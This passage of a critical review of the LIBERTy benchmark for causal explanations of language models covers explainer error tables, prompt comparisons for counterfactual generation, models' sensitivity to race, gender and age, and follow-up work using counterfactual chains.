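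*Compared to What?* (2026) similarly points out that every counterfactual edit combines the intended change with incidental changes in wording. Changing a patient's gender in questions from MedQA, a medical exam dataset, changed 14.9% of a language model's predictions, but the paper warns against concluding that the model is especially sensitive to gender. LIBERTy could measure the effect of incidental wording changes by having GPT-4o generate text for the same person twice from slightly different prompts, with every concept unchanged.

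### The winning method's advantage

FT Match's encoder is a DeBERTa trained to predict the dataset's label, and so is one of the explained models. The two probably rely on much the same features. FT Match becomes less accurate as the explained model becomes less similar to this encoder.

| Explained model | FT Match | ConVecs | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
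| T5, fine-tuned | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-2.5, fine-tuned | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1, prompted | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

FT Match's average of 0.34 depends on three of the five models being fine-tuned. FT Match still has the lowest error on GPT-4o, but its lead over ConVecs shrinks from 0.18 to 0.04.

FT Match's error of 0.11 for DeBERTa on the nurses is surprisingly low. An interview doesn't show whether the nurse would have worked in another department, so some error in the total effect is unavoidable. A label-trained encoder also tends to pick matches with the same label, which should hide effects. Toker and colleagues write that their comparison of matching methods agrees with the one on CEBaB, but FT Match's result does not. When Gat and colleagues matched reviews with an encoder trained on star ratings, it did no better than random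 matching. Toker and colleagues do not explain this second reversal.

### Which prompt worked best

Toker and colleagues tried four prompts for generating counterfactuals, using the job applications and the three fine-tuned models. All four prompts specify the change to make. The table lists what else each prompt does, based on the paper's description.

| Prompt | Further instruction | Error | Order-faithfulness |
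|---|---|---|---|
| Only Change | None | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Fix All | Keep every other concept fixed | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Fix Confounders | Keep the confounders fixed | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mediators and Confounders | Keep the confounders fixed and name the mediators, which may change | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Fix All did better than Mediators and Confounders on both measures, according to the paper's own figures. The paper nevertheless says that Mediators and Confounders performed best, and uses it in all the other experiments.

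The Fix All prompt printed in the appendix lists the other concepts and says that some are causally linked to the target and may need adjusting. It doesn't tell Gemini to keep them fixed. If Toker and colleagues ran this prompt, the best results came from a method that left Gemini to select what else should change, so they don't show that asking for a direct effect works better even when the reference is a total effect.

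The choice of prompt explains little of the reversal in either case. The Fix All prompt would have lowered generation's error by 0.03, while FT Match's error was 0.28 lower than generation's on the same models and texts.

### How the models react to race, gender and age

LIBERTy's pairs can also measure how sensitive each model is to a concept. The table gives the average total change in class probabilities when race, gender or age changes. The last row gives the effect on the true label in the SCM.

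| Model | Applicants: race | Gender | Age | Nurses: race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.715 | 0.432 | 0.613 | 0.350 | 1.192 | 0.758 |
| T5 | 0.742 | 0.398 | 0.513 | 0.421 | 0.743 | 0.512 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.522 | 0.361 | 0.503 | 0.691 | 1.314 | 1.045 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.374 | 0.283 | 0.397 | 0.224 | 0.227 | 0.226 |
| GPT-4o | 0.417 | 0.208 | 0.355 | 0.724 | 0.594 | 0.300 |
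| True label | 0.636 | 0.369 | 0.913 | 0.484 | 1.271 | 1.154 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that Llama and GPT-4o react less to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to. Most figures for these two models are low, but in the nurse data, race affected GPT-4o more than it affected any other model, and more than it affects the true label.

These are total effects, so they don't show that a nurse's race directly affects GPT-4o's output either. In the SCM, changing race from African American to Asian adds 1.2 to the nurse's department value before rounding, and department had the largest effect on GPT-4o of any concept, at 1.203. Much of the effect of race may therefore come through the department. Testing this would require pairs in which race changes and the department stays the same.

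Llama's results give little support to the explanation that safety training weakened the models' reactions to demographics. On the nurses, Llama reacted as weakly to department and seniority as to race and gender, so it cannot have been ignoring demographics in particular. In GPT-4o's ratings of applicants, gender had an effect of 0.208, close to the effects of certificates (0.227) and volunteering (0.251), which developers have no obvious reason to suppress. A simpler explanation for the weak reactions is that neither model learned from LIBERTy's labels. Comparing each model with a version from before its safety training would be a better test of that training's effect.

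Toker and colleagues find that Qwen reflects the SCM most accurately among the fine-tuned models. This holds for the nurses, where Qwen's seven effects differ from the true ones by 0.10 on average, but not for the applicants, where Qwen's differ by 0.22 and DeBERTa's by 0.18.

### Later work

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated LIBERTy's comparison of explainers. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on LIBERTy, reused the patients' posts for another purpose in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*. They had language models identify the concepts behind their own diagnoses, then inferred a causal graph from those concepts to the prediction. All three models found concepts that corresponded to the symptoms in LIBERTy's SCM, but the graphs connecting those concepts differed from model to model.

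Their method needs many rewritten texts, and they check each one before using it. The language model rewrites a text so that one concept supports a diagnosis more strongly or less strongly, then labels all the concepts in the result. A rewrite passes only if the intended concept changed as requested and at most one or two others changed. If it fails, the model receives an explanation of what went wrong and tries again, up to five times.

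A similar check might have caught the problem with LIBERTy's patient rewrites. It would have to allow mediators to change, because a correct counterfactual of James changes his department as well as his gender. A strict limit on other changes would favour rewrites that show only direct effects. The check also depends on the accuracy of the model's labels. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues use the same model to write and judge the texts, and they acknowledge that its mistakes can carry over from one step to the next.
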